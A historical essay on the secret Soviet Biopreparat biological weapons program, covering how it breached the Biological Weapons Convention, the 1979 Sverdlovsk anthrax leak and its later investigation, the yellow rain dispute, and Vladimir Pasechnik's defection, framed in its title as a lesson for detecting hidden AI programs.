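# Biopreparat: the secret Soviet biological weapons program under Gorbachev, and what it implies about hidden AI programs

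## What the Soviet Union promised and what it secretly built

Biopreparat was a Soviet organization that made vaccines, antibiotics and other medical products, and also did much of the country's secret work on biological weapons. Soviet officials presented it as a civilian biotechnology concern, but the Ministry of Defense funded and supervised it. It was part of the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons program that any country has run, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The program expanded while Moscow was negotiating, signing and ratifying the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and it continued while Mikhail Gorbachev was cutting other arms and reassuring the West. Western governments grasped its size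 only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989. The case bears on whether a state or a company could publicly accept limits on artificial intelligence and secretly break them.

Most of what outsiders know about the program's organization comes from people who worked in Biopreparat and later defected, wrote memoirs or gave interviews. The Defense Ministry's papers remain closed. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that none of the officers who ran the program has discussed it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Historians therefore know Biopreparat much better than they know the ministry it served.

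### The treaty

Until the chemical weapons treaty of the 1990s, the BWC was the only agreement to outlaw an entire class of weapons. Under Article I, which the National Academies reprint, each member undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use germs or toxins in war. The article also bans the germs and toxins themselves in kinds or amounts that a state cannot justify by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Article II gave members nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy whatever they held or turn it to peaceful use.

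That exception allows a state to keep dangerous pathogens, grow them and infect laboratory animals with them if it is making vaccines or working out how to protect its soldiers. The treaty doesn't list forbidden organisms or set numerical limits on quantity. The same experiment can therefore belong to a legal defensive program or an illegal offensive one, depending on what the people in charge intend to do with the result. Much of the equipment is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a fermenter that grows bacteria for an antibiotics factory can also grow bacteria for a bomb.

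The text began as a British proposal. Negotiators had until then handled chemical and biological weapons together, and the Soviet Union wanted to keep it that way. On 10 July 1969 Fred Mulley, the British minister for disarmament, presented a separate draft on biological weapons to the disarmament conference in Geneva. It banned the use of biological weapons in any circumstances and research aimed at producing them. It also set up a complaints procedure, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), a chronology of chemical and biological arms control, prints in full. A state that believed it was under biological attack could complain directly to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. A state that only suspected another of making the weapons had to complain to the Security Council, and the Secretary-General would investigate if the Council asked.

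The proposal did not include routine inspection. According to Hansard (1969), the official record of parliamentary debates, Mulley told the House of Commons eleven days later that the nature of the weapons made it impossible for any advance inspection to guarantee that nobody was making them illicitly. British officials did not claim to offer a verification system, but they preferred an unverified ban to none.

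In November 1969 the United States renounced its offensive biological weapons program, and it came to support the British approach. The Soviet Union insisted on a joint chemical and biological treaty until 30 March 1971, when it submitted its own draft of a biological treaty. That day, in a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, titled *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, Guhin judged the Soviet text on first reading to be very close to the British one. The Americans and Soviets then negotiated the final language. On 5 August 1971 the United States and a group of seven Soviet-bloc states submitted identical drafts, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). Britain refused to sponsor the joint text and within a week proposed changes together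 with Canada, according to press headlines in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*.

Some of the British proposals were lost in negotiation. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress, Leitenberg (2014) says the American-Soviet negotiation removed the ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification. The research ban was dropped, although the final treaty still forbids states to "develop" the weapons, but "on-site verification" overstates what the British had offered. Joseph Godber, a Foreign Office minister, gave a narrower account in Hansard (1971), saying the main losses were the express ban on use and the complaints procedure that ran through the Secretary-General. The final treaty kept only a right to complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and a promise to cooperate in any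 investigation the Council might start.

The British draft probably would not have caught the Soviet program. Under the British text, as under the final treaty, a complaint about secret production, as opposed to use, went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The draft's research ban covered only research "aimed at" forbidden production, so a government could have answered an accusation by calling the work defensive, as Soviet officials later did. The larger gap was the lack of routine inspections, which the British had never thought could work.

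Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force on 26 March 1975. When the Soviet Union ratified it in February 1975, it stated that it possessed no biological weapons and had nothing to notify. Leitenberg dates the Soviet violation from that year.

### The secret organization

By then the program was almost half a century old. The Red Army had started it in 1928, and after the Second World War military institutes turned several natural disease agents into weapons. In the late 1960s it was stagnating. The biologist Igor Domaradskij, later a leading scientist in Biopreparat, recalled that it produced so little that the high command considered ending it. But at the end of 1971, a few months after the United States and the Soviet Union had produced their joint treaty text, the Central Committee of the Communist Party under Leonid Brezhnev approved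 a huge expansion that would apply the new techniques of genetic engineering to weapons. Ambitious scientists, eager generals and suspicion of the American renunciation all contributed to the decision.

Accounts differ on when Biopreparat began because several official acts led to its creation. Zilinskas traces it to a top-secret edict of 1971. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, gives a joint decree of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers (the Soviet cabinet) in 1973. On 24 April 1974, the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry, an ordinary civilian agency, issued the order that created the organization, which took over its first factories two months later. Soviet leaders probably decided on the program in 1971, authorized its civilian arm in 1973 and established that arm in 1974.

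The military controlled Biopreparat. The General Staff, the planning headquarters of the armed forces, replaced the office that had run the older program with the 15th Directorate. Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had been Stalin's minister of health, led the directorate until 1985. It funded Biopreparat, supplied most of its staff and coordinated its work with that of the army's own institutes. The Military-Industrial Commission, which ranked above the ministries, oversaw every Soviet weapon from development to procurement. Zilinskas thinks the commission had little say in the original decision because its members knew nothing about biotechnology, but he and Leitenberg came to regard its later role as crucial to keeping the program alive. An interagency council on molecular biology and genetics, whose name did not reveal its military purpose, provided scientific direction.

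Four organizations did most of the work, with help from institutes of the Academy of Sciences. The staff figures in the table are Smithson's.

| Body | Part in the program | Main sites | Staff on weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defense | Research, production and open-air testing | Kirov, Zagorsk, Sverdlovsk; test range on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea | About 15,000 |
| Biopreparat | Research with the new genetic techniques; production plants | Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad, Lyubuchany, Stepnogorsk | About 30,000 |
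| Ministry of Agriculture | Weapons against livestock and crops | Vladimir, Pokrov, Golitsino, Otar, Tashkent | About 10,000 |
| Ministry of Health | Search for useful disease agents | About a dozen research and anti-plague institutes | No separate figure |

Biopreparat's institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, worked on bacteria, and its institute at Koltsovo, in Siberia, worked on viruses. The institute at Lyubuchany worked on the immune system, and Pasechnik directed the one in Leningrad. Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, had a development and production plant.

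Smithson estimates that the whole program employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. Her figures for the separate bodies add up to 55,000, so the remaining 10,000 presumably worked for the Health Ministry, the Academy and smaller contributors. Her figure of 30,000 for Biopreparat covers only employees who worked on the weapons program, while estimates of 30,000 to 40,000 refer to its entire workforce, including people who made ordinary medicines. These figures rest in large part on the memoir of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who defected in 1992, so they are best read as a well-placed insider's estimates rather than payroll counts.

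The counts of sites are also inconsistent. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 facilities for all four bodies together. Smithson gives the same range, but also counts just under 40 in Biopreparat alone, alongside a dozen or so military institutes and the others. Some lists evidently include design bureaus and instrument makers that other lists omit.

### Who inside knew

Biopreparat had tens of thousands of staff, too many to trust with a secret, so most of them were never told it. Soviet security officers called a cover story a "legend," and Biopreparat's institutes had two. The open legend was that an institute did civilian research. About 15 percent of the work really was civilian, which gave managers something to show outsiders. The closed legend was for staff who could see that the institute did more than civilian research. Managers told them that it was developing defenses against biological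 attack, and that the Americans were preparing one.

Only people above that level learned that the work was offensive. Smithson divides them into scientists who received an overview of selected weapons projects and a smaller group who knew the details of particular projects and how they connected. Other accounts treat everyone who knew the offensive purpose as a single level, so some writers count three levels of secrecy and others four. Scientists signed a new secrecy pledge at each level. The clearance for the offensive work was called F, and Zilinskas compares it to the American clearance for the most sensitive compartments of intelligence.

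The best illustration is Koltsovo, the virus institute later named Vector, where about 30 of the 4,200 staff, or one in 140, held F clearance. The total of 65,000 counts people whose work served the program, but only a small fraction of them could have told an outsider, from direct knowledge, what the program was for. Nobody has published the same ratio for the other institutes, so it would be rash to assume it applied to all of them.

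Scientists who had not been officially told the purpose of their work could still suspect it. New recruits found it odd that their managers forbade them to discuss it with the laboratory next door, and they noticed the guards on nearby buildings. Domaradskij remarked that only a novice could have missed the point. Smithson writes that one scientist vomited within minutes of hearing the truth. But suspicions were hard to act on. The KGB, the Soviet security police, had two departments inside each institute, which controlled documents and communications and watched the staff. Many scientists lived in closed towns that appeared on no public map. Only a trusted handful could travel abroad, no newspaper would have printed a complaint, and people who wanted to leave feared the consequences.

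The secrecy extended to the treaty itself. Scientists at the army's institutes knew about the BWC, but their superiors assured them that the United States was breaking it. Biopreparat scientists have said that nobody told them about the treaty. In 1975 *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that it had come into force but left out Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Diplomats could also repeat the closed legend abroad, because the defensive research that managers described to their laboratory workers is lawful under the BWC.

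Knowledge of the program was compartmentalized even at the top of the state. Officials referred to it in documents as "special problems" and identified institutes by post office box numbers. Between 1990 and 1993, three American researchers interviewed former Soviet strategic planners about how Moscow had built its forces and planned its wars. Zilinskas searched the resulting two volumes and found neither "biology" nor "biological". He thinks that even within the General Staff only a few people had known. The program had a higher classification than the nuclear weapons program, in his view because biological weapons were about to become illegal and nuclear weapons were not.

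### Plants in waiting

A state can prepare to use biological weapons without a large stockpile by keeping mobilization capacity, meaning factories that make harmless products in peacetime and can switch to weapons at short notice. The Soviet Union had at least seven or eight such plants. Leitenberg estimates that together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of receiving the order, which would have come in anticipation of a major war.

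The idea was older than the treaty. In the late 1950s, under Nikita Khrushchev, the government built chemical factories at Berdsk, near Novosibirsk, and at Omutninsk, near Kirov, that could switch from civilian microbiology to weapons production in an emergency. Biopreparat took over both in 1974.

Stepnogorsk became the most important example. In 1979 a military production plant in Sverdlovsk, a large industrial city in the Urals, accidentally released anthrax spores over the city and nearby villages. The army closed the plant and, according to Zilinskas, moved its production role to Stepnogorsk, which had a civilian owner, Biopreparat. Alibek ran Stepnogorsk before his promotion to Moscow. Analysts estimate it could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a ten-month cycle. Its value was in being ready to produce on that scale, and it did not need to make anything like that much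 in peacetime.

Keeping plants on standby helped the Soviet Union hide its violation of the BWC. The treaty forbids stockpiling, and a plant on standby has next to no stockpile. It also forbids equipment designed to use germs as weapons, which on a plain reading does not include fermenters. The evidence of guilt was in plans, clearances and what managers knew, all of which the KGB guarded. The Soviet Union also held some finished stocks, made from older strains without genetic modification, and tested its weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Both clearly breached the treaty, but military fences and the island's location made them hard for outsiders to see.

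### Public and secret steps, 1969 to 1992

| Year | In public | In secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Britain proposes a biological weapons treaty; the United States ends its offensive program | The Soviet program, under way since 1928, is stagnating |
| 1971 | Moscow tables its own draft, then a joint text with Washington | The Central Committee approves a large expansion |
| 1972 | Governments sign the BWC in Washington, London and Moscow | An interagency council starts directing the new research |
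| 1973–74 | | Decrees and orders create the 15th Directorate and Biopreparat |
| 1975 | The BWC comes into force; Moscow states that it has no biological weapons | Weapons work continues |
| 1979 | Anthrax breaks out in Sverdlovsk; Moscow conceals the cause | The army moves production to Stepnogorsk |
| 1985 | Gorbachev takes office | Smirnov retires; the program goes on |
| 1986 | Gorbachev proposes a world without nuclear weapons | The Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, discusses destroying stocks and keeping the rest |
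| 1989 | | Pasechnik defects to Britain |
| 1990 | | Britain and the United States protest privately |
| 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves | Western experts visit the first Soviet sites |
| 1992 | Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admits the program; Russia, Britain and the United States agree on further visits | Alibek defects |

Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and halted Soviet nuclear tests that summer. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by the end of the century. In 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty that scrapped both countries' intermediate-range missiles and let each side inspect the other's missile sites. The next year he announced a cut of half a million men in the Soviet armed forces. Treaties on tanks and other conventional arms in Europe and on long-range nuclear weapons followed in 1990 and 1991, and his diplomats accepted that a ban on chemical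 weapons would bring foreign inspectors onto Soviet soil. These were real concessions, and he made them over the objections of his own Defense Ministry. Throughout, Soviet officials filed declarations under the BWC that described a purely defensive program. Meanwhile, Biopreparat was growing. It had also taken on much of the country's civilian drug production, and by 1988 it had at least 40 facilities in 15 cities.

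## What outsiders could see before 1989

Western governments followed Soviet biology through satellites, intercepted communications, emigrants' stories and published science, but they underestimated the weapons program for most of two decades. In 1969 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed that the Soviet military doubted the value of biological weapons. According to Smithson, the agency reasoned that the effects were delayed and unpredictable and that the general population was vulnerable to them. The CIA thought Moscow had defenses and some ability to retaliate in kind, and that commanders of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact might be allowed to use germs if an enemy was driving them back. Otherwise it expected political considerations to "weigh very heavily" against Soviet first use. The judgment probably comes from an estimate dated 13 February 1969 in *National Intelligence Estimates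 Published During 1969* (1970), an internal CIA list. The judgment informed Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons nine months later.

Smithson calls the CIA "far off the mark", because Soviet war plans paired biological strikes with nuclear ones. But her account of those plans relies heavily on Alibek and mostly describes the 1980s. In 1969 the Soviet program was stagnating, so the CIA may have judged the generals' attitude fairly accurately. The Central Committee reversed course two years later, but analysts could see nothing from abroad that showed their estimate was out of date.

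Published science was misleading too, because it left out the fastest-growing part of Soviet genetics. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's backing, had suppressed genetics in the Soviet Union for decades, and the country's reputation in the field was still poor. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports a talk in which Leitenberg discussed how an ambitious genetic engineering program grew up there anyway. He attributed this to biologists who had promoted the weapons work as a quick way to rebuild their discipline.

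The first strong evidence of the Soviet program came from an accident rather than from satellites. National technical means, a state's own satellites and sensors, had worked well for counting missile silos and submarines, but a biological weapons plant has few outward features that distinguish it from a vaccine factory or a brewery.

### Rumors from a closed city

Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people, was off limits to most foreigners. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet emigrants briefly reported that a germ accident somewhere in Russia had killed thousands. American analysts treated such stories cautiously at first, as the declassified documents in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) show. On 15 October the CIA passed on an emigrant's account of 40 to 60 deaths in Sverdlovsk in May. The agency knew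 of a suspect installation in the city, but it regarded a weapons accident as only one possible explanation and found too little evidence to allege unlawful storage. Two weeks later the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) also had reports of a military quarantine, but it was no more certain.

Early in 1980 the Frankfurt newspaper reported an explosion the previous April at a secret military installation, a cloud of anthrax spores and about a thousand deaths. After British and West German newspapers picked up the story, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military base in the south of the city, and signs that the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had visited. The United States had evidently collected this evidence months earlier, but analysts saw little significance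 in it until emigrants told them where and when to look.

By March the DIA had four Soviet informants. Smithson considers a physician the most important of them, because he had spoken to doctors who treated the victims. The symptoms did not fit anthrax caught from food or through a cut in the skin. Several military reservists who had been at the base died of anthrax of the lungs within hours of reaching a hospital. Many other victims worked at a nearby ceramics factory. The informants said that about ten days after the accident, a district epidemiologist began telling hospital doctors that contaminated meat was responsible. The DIA could not confirm that the base made weapons, but it concluded the evidence pointed "strongly to an illegal store of biological agents".

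On 24 March 1980 the Soviet news agency TASS called the accusation a lie and attributed the deaths to tainted meat in a region where anthrax was endemic. The State Department rejected this explanation and asked for confidential talks between the two countries' medical and veterinary specialists. The Soviet replies did not satisfy the department, and American diplomats suspected that Moscow might invite the World Health Organization to investigate on terms that kept foreign experts out of Sverdlovsk.

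### The tainted-meat story

The Soviet explanation was a good cover story because parts of it were true. Anthrax had circulated among the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city died of it in April 1979. Veterinarians reported those deaths before doctors reported human ones. In 1980 Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals described an outbreak among animals, followed by intestinal anthrax in people who had eaten the meat and skin anthrax in people who had handled the animals.

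The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, to review its evidence, and he was skeptical. American analysts thought that spores from the base had killed the first victims and that contaminated meat had killed later ones, since people went on dying for nearly two months. But the agency's reports contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax, and Meselson thought this cast doubt on the informants, most of whom were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who spoke fluent Russian and was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that even a leak of spores would not prove a violation, because the spores could have come from lawful defensive research.

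In 1986 Soviet officials invited Meselson to Moscow, where he met four physicians who had been sent to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. That September he told American officials that the Soviet account had gaps but "seemed to hang together", and that he wanted to check it. The State Department said he had failed to pursue "tough questions". In April 1988 Soviet doctors presented their case in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They reported 96 human cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths, all from the intestinal form. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

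The CIA was not persuaded, and in May 1988 it circulated a top-secret critique subtitled "The Deception Continues". Among other things, the critique examined the Soviet doctors' explanation for why so many of the dead were men. They had said that the head of the household got the largest portion of meat, and that drinkers with ulcers or gastritis were more susceptible.

The presentations worked because the Soviet doctors offered case numbers, dates and autopsy findings, while the American agencies could not publish their satellite images or name their informants. But all of the Soviet data came from the government under suspicion, which had not allowed any independent scientist into the city to check it. By 1989 and 1990, Soviet officials were arguing in private over whether to keep defending the story.

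### Mapping the victims

Independent researchers reached Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Meselson led a team there in June 1992 and went back in August 1993. His wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, directed the interviews with families. Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said in May 1992 that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". A few months later the head of his disarmament committee publicly doubted this explanation.

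*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports their results. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. The most useful was a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. The researchers checked it against gravestones in the victims' section of a city cemetery, pathologists' notes and hospital lists. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

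Local pathologists had also kept specimens from their autopsies. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) described 42 bodies, a majority of the dead. All had bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes that drain the lungs, which is characteristic of inhaled anthrax. This nearly ruled out the tainted-meat story, but it did not show where the spores had come from.

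To find the source, Meselson's team needed to know where people had been when they inhaled the spores, and home addresses alone were a poor guide. The best evidence for the date came from five men who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. Their classes began on Monday, 2 April, and they went home every evening, so they were presumably exposed during the day that week.

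The team then had enough information to map where 66 patients, some of whom had survived, would have been in the daytime that week. It placed reservists at the base, most employees at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on vacation at home. Fifty-seven of the patients were in a strip about 4 kilometers long, from Compound 19 to the city's southern edge. Three more lived in the strip but worked outside it. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that could have taken them there: a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker.

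Livestock died of anthrax in six villages farther out along the same line, up to 50 kilometers from the base. One document records the forced slaughter of a sheep on 28 March, before the suspected release, but the first animal deaths with a documented diagnosis of anthrax were on 5 April.

Weather records from the city's airport show that, in the days before the first people fell ill, the wind blew along this line only on 2 April, when it came from the north from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of readings showed a wind from that direction. The first human and animal cases appeared two or three days after 2 April. The researchers concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 that day and drifted south.

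Russian critics had objected that a leak at the base should have killed far more people nearby than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud thins as it travels but passes over more people, so the number of cases falls much more slowly with distance than the concentration does. They lacked exact locations for people inside the two military compounds and could not explain why nobody under 24 had fallen ill.

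Meselson told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the findings were "definitive proof". They confirmed the main American charge, that the disease had come through the air from the base. But many details in the American reports were wrong, including some that analysts had used as evidence.

| American reports, 1979–81 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| An explosion released the spores | Maintenance workers failed to replace a filter in a vent |
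| Estimates of deaths ran from 40 to 2,000 | 66 documented deaths |
| The army handled the outbreak almost alone and kept civilian doctors away | Civilian doctors and health officials ran the response; soldiers took little part |
| Later victims caught anthrax from contaminated meat | Most or all victims breathed in spores on one day, and some fell ill weeks later |
| Tens of kilograms of spores escaped | Disputed; estimates range from a few milligrams to several kilograms |

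### How much escaped, and what kind

The last row of the table bears on whether the base was breaking the treaty, because a laboratory lawfully testing vaccines could have leaked less than a gram but not several kilograms. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how many spores it takes to infect a person, and for that they had to rely on conflicting animal experiments. They added that nobody yet knew what work the base had been doing. The DIA had put the leak at up to 10 kilograms in 1986. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American biological weapons program, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" when they heard Meselson's figure. Smithson gives an intermediate figure of about 100 grams.

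Both sides may have read too much into the estimates of how much anthrax escaped. A factory that makes tons of anthrax can lose a gram through a faulty vent, so even the lowest estimate does not show that the base was only a laboratory. The evidence that Compound 19 was producing anthrax on an industrial scale came from Alibek and others who had worked in the program.

Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues (1998), in *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims*, tested preserved autopsy tissue for a stretch of DNA that differs between strains of anthrax. A single strain carries only one version. They found at least four of the five versions then known, which suggests several strains and fits a laboratory's collection better than one infected herd. In a 1998 interview, however, Valentin Yevstigneyev, a Russian general in the directorate responsible for biological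 defense, used the same finding to argue against a laboratory accident, saying that one accident would not have released four strains.

Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, used better sequencing technology to reconstruct nearly the whole genome from the tissue of two victims. It resembled an ordinary wild Russian strain and was closely related to strains used in vaccines. They found no inserted genes and none of the known mutations that make anthrax resistant to drugs. They also found no mixture of strains, but the 1998 tests had not found one in these two samples either, so the result doesn't settle whether the earlier finding of a mixture was correct.

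Neither study could show what the spores were for. The Soviet military's older stocks were unmodified strains, so the absence of genetic engineering does not rule out weapons work at the base. But a laboratory testing a vaccine would also use an unmodified strain.

### Yellow rain

While American officials were pressing the case on Sverdlovsk, they made a second accusation, which did not hold up under investigation. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had said that aircraft released a yellow substance, which became known as yellow rain, and that people beneath it sickened and died. American analysts had a sample of vegetation from Cambodia that appeared to contain trichothecenes, poisons made by fungi.

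A secret intelligence estimate of 2 February 1982 went much further. According to Wampler and Blanton, it concluded that the best explanation for all the evidence was that the Soviet Union had developed the toxins, supplied them to Laotian and Vietnamese forces and helped turn them into weapons. It reported thousands of deaths since 1976. At about the same time, State Department lawyers considered how to formally charge Moscow with violating the BWC, treating Sverdlovsk and the Asian reports as parts of one case.

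The physical evidence for yellow rain was discredited over the next few years. Scientists who examined the yellow spots under a microscope found that they were largely pollen. Meselson and the bee biologist Thomas Seeley argued that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in swarms and defecate in flight. The pollen grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them, and in 1984 the two men saw such a shower in Thailand. British government scientists and the US Army's laboratory tested further samples and did not find the toxins. A team of American officials in Thailand reviewed the refugees' testimony and could not substantiate the attacks. Wampler and Blanton describe the charge as eventually "found to be unsubstantiated".

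Washington never formally withdrew the yellow rain accusation. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet from 1986, accused Moscow in a single sentence of maintaining an offensive biological program and of helping to produce toxins and transfer them to its allies in Southeast Asia. Readers who knew that the toxin claim was collapsing had reason to distrust the claim about the offensive program. Wampler and Blanton think the yellow rain affair probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, and other skeptics drew similar conclusions.

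The two charges rested on very different evidence. The Sverdlovsk charge concerned one outbreak in one city, and it drew on satellite images, intercepted signals and several informants, who agreed on the main facts even if they were wrong about details. The yellow rain charge covered several countries and years, and it depended on refugee testimony that nobody could check on the spot and laboratory results that other laboratories could not reproduce. Someone weighing the charges separately in 1984 could reasonably have believed the one about Sverdlovsk and doubted the one about yellow rain, but American officials kept presenting them together.

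### What a site reveals from outside

By the mid-1980s, outsiders knew where Compound 19 was, that the army ran and guarded it, and that it had probably released anthrax. They did not know why the army kept anthrax there. In 1990 and 1991, officials from the base told Russian newspapers that in 1979 they had been developing a better vaccine and knew of no leak. Yevstigneyev later claimed that the laboratory had held only "a few ampoules" of anthrax for testing vaccines. Satellite images and intercepted signals could not refute either statement. Meselson's map could refute the denial of a leak, but not the claim about vaccines.

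American agencies tried to infer the Soviet program's purpose from its size. In 1986 the DIA argued that the effort was too large to justify by "any reasonable standard" as protective or peaceful. This argument was stronger than one based on a single site, because a state can explain away one laboratory more easily than dozens. But it required the DIA to know how many sites there were and what they did, and Biopreparat's civilian front hid much of the program. Wampler and Blanton judge that the American allegations of the 1980s, which many scientists considered exaggerated, understated the problem.

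The accident also came too late, and in the wrong place, to show outsiders where the program was going. The Soviet Union had been violating the BWC for four years when the spores escaped, and the detection lag, the time from the start of a violation until others can prove it, was far longer. Meselson's proof of the leak appeared 15 years after the outbreak and depended on Russian permission to visit the city. The army had meanwhile moved production to Stepnogorsk, and American officials learned the full extent of the plant there only after independent Kazakhstan let an American team inside in 1995.

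## What the defectors said, and how well it held up

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a 52-year-old Soviet biophysicist, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and could tell British intelligence what the Soviet laboratories were for, which satellite images and the Sverdlovsk outbreak had left unclear. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States three years later. Britain and the United States based their secret protests to Moscow on Pasechnik's information, and historians still depend on both men for much of what they know about the program. Some of Alibek's later claims, however, conflict with other evidence.

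### Pasechnik's defection

Pasechnik had trained as a physicist and studied polymers. In 1974 the Defense Ministry offered him his own institute. Wright's Guardian obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), describes an unlimited budget and a staff of 400 of the best scientists. But in his first interview, published in Urban's *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993), Pasechnik recalled fighting the bureaucracy for staff, equipment and buildings. The institute began to work in earnest only in 1980.

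Nobody told Pasechnik directly why the institute existed. He learned its purpose from top-secret papers he received as director. According to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), another obituary, he had grown suspicious when military specialists in biological warfare arrived at the institute. At first he accepted the argument that the Soviet Union had to keep up with similar American work. When he stopped believing this, he tried to move the institute into medicine, but his superiors would not let him test a compound he had developed as a cancer drug and instead used it in weapons research.

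Pasechnik began planning his escape in 1988, although the authorities had never allowed him to travel abroad. *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001), drawing on a 1994 book by the British journalist James Adams, reports that in 1989 he volunteered to complete a purchase from a French maker of laboratory equipment. His superiors rewarded his good work by letting him go to Toulouse to sign the contracts, but he contacted the British embassy in Paris instead. The Times adds that he had to slip away from his KGB minder. According to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006), British intelligence checked his identity within a few hours and flew him to England. His wife and children eventually joined him there.

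Published accounts disagree about the circumstances and date of Pasechnik's defection. Urban wrote that he defected during a business trip to Britain, and Wright that he was attending a scientific conference. Paris has the best support as the location, since Zilinskas, Saxon and The Times all give it. March 1989 has also been published as the date, but Leitenberg and Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, both put the defection in late October.

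### What he told the British

Christopher Davis, an analyst on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, helped question Pasechnik over the following months and described the experience in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an American television interview. He said that by the middle to late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed the Soviet Union had a substantial secret program, but academics had dismissed the idea and the analysts could not prove it. They had "quite a lot of the bones" and a little flesh, but no details about weapons.

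The first message about Pasechnik dismayed Davis because it suggested a strategic program. Analysts had been debating whether any Soviet biological weapons were tactical, meant to help win a battle, or strategic, meant to change the outcome of a war by striking the enemy's homeland. Pasechnik described work on plague, and Davis came to regard plague and smallpox as the preferred strategic weapons because both spread from person to person.

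Pasechnik also explained how the institutes fitted together. His own was in the middle of Leningrad, so it worked with harmless vaccine strains and studied how to make disease agents more effective as weapons. The work with dangerous germs went on at Obolensk and Koltsovo. A visitor to his institute would have found no dangerous germs, and most of its equipment had an innocent explanation, but someone who had seen the orders could connect it to the other sites.

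He told Urban that biological shells would be of little use on a battlefield, because plague takes so long to make people ill that the battle might already be over. A defector hoping to impress his hosts would have had little reason to volunteer this. He did think an attack on a city would cause enormous loss of life and national panic. He also said that Biopreparat's council had discussed having special forces release a disease in an undeclared war, which a government could then deny.

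### Why the British believed him

Accounts differ on how quickly officials believed Pasechnik. Wright says they were cautious at first because few people in the West had heard of him. Davis remembers that his arrival finally let British analysts substantiate their claims. Both may be right, since people who already suspected a large program needed less persuading than the ministers who would have to accuse Moscow of running one.

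His position as a serving institute director gave his account considerable weight. It also filled gaps in the information analysts already had without contradicting it. They could question him for months and bring in specialists from different fields, which would make an invented story hard to sustain.

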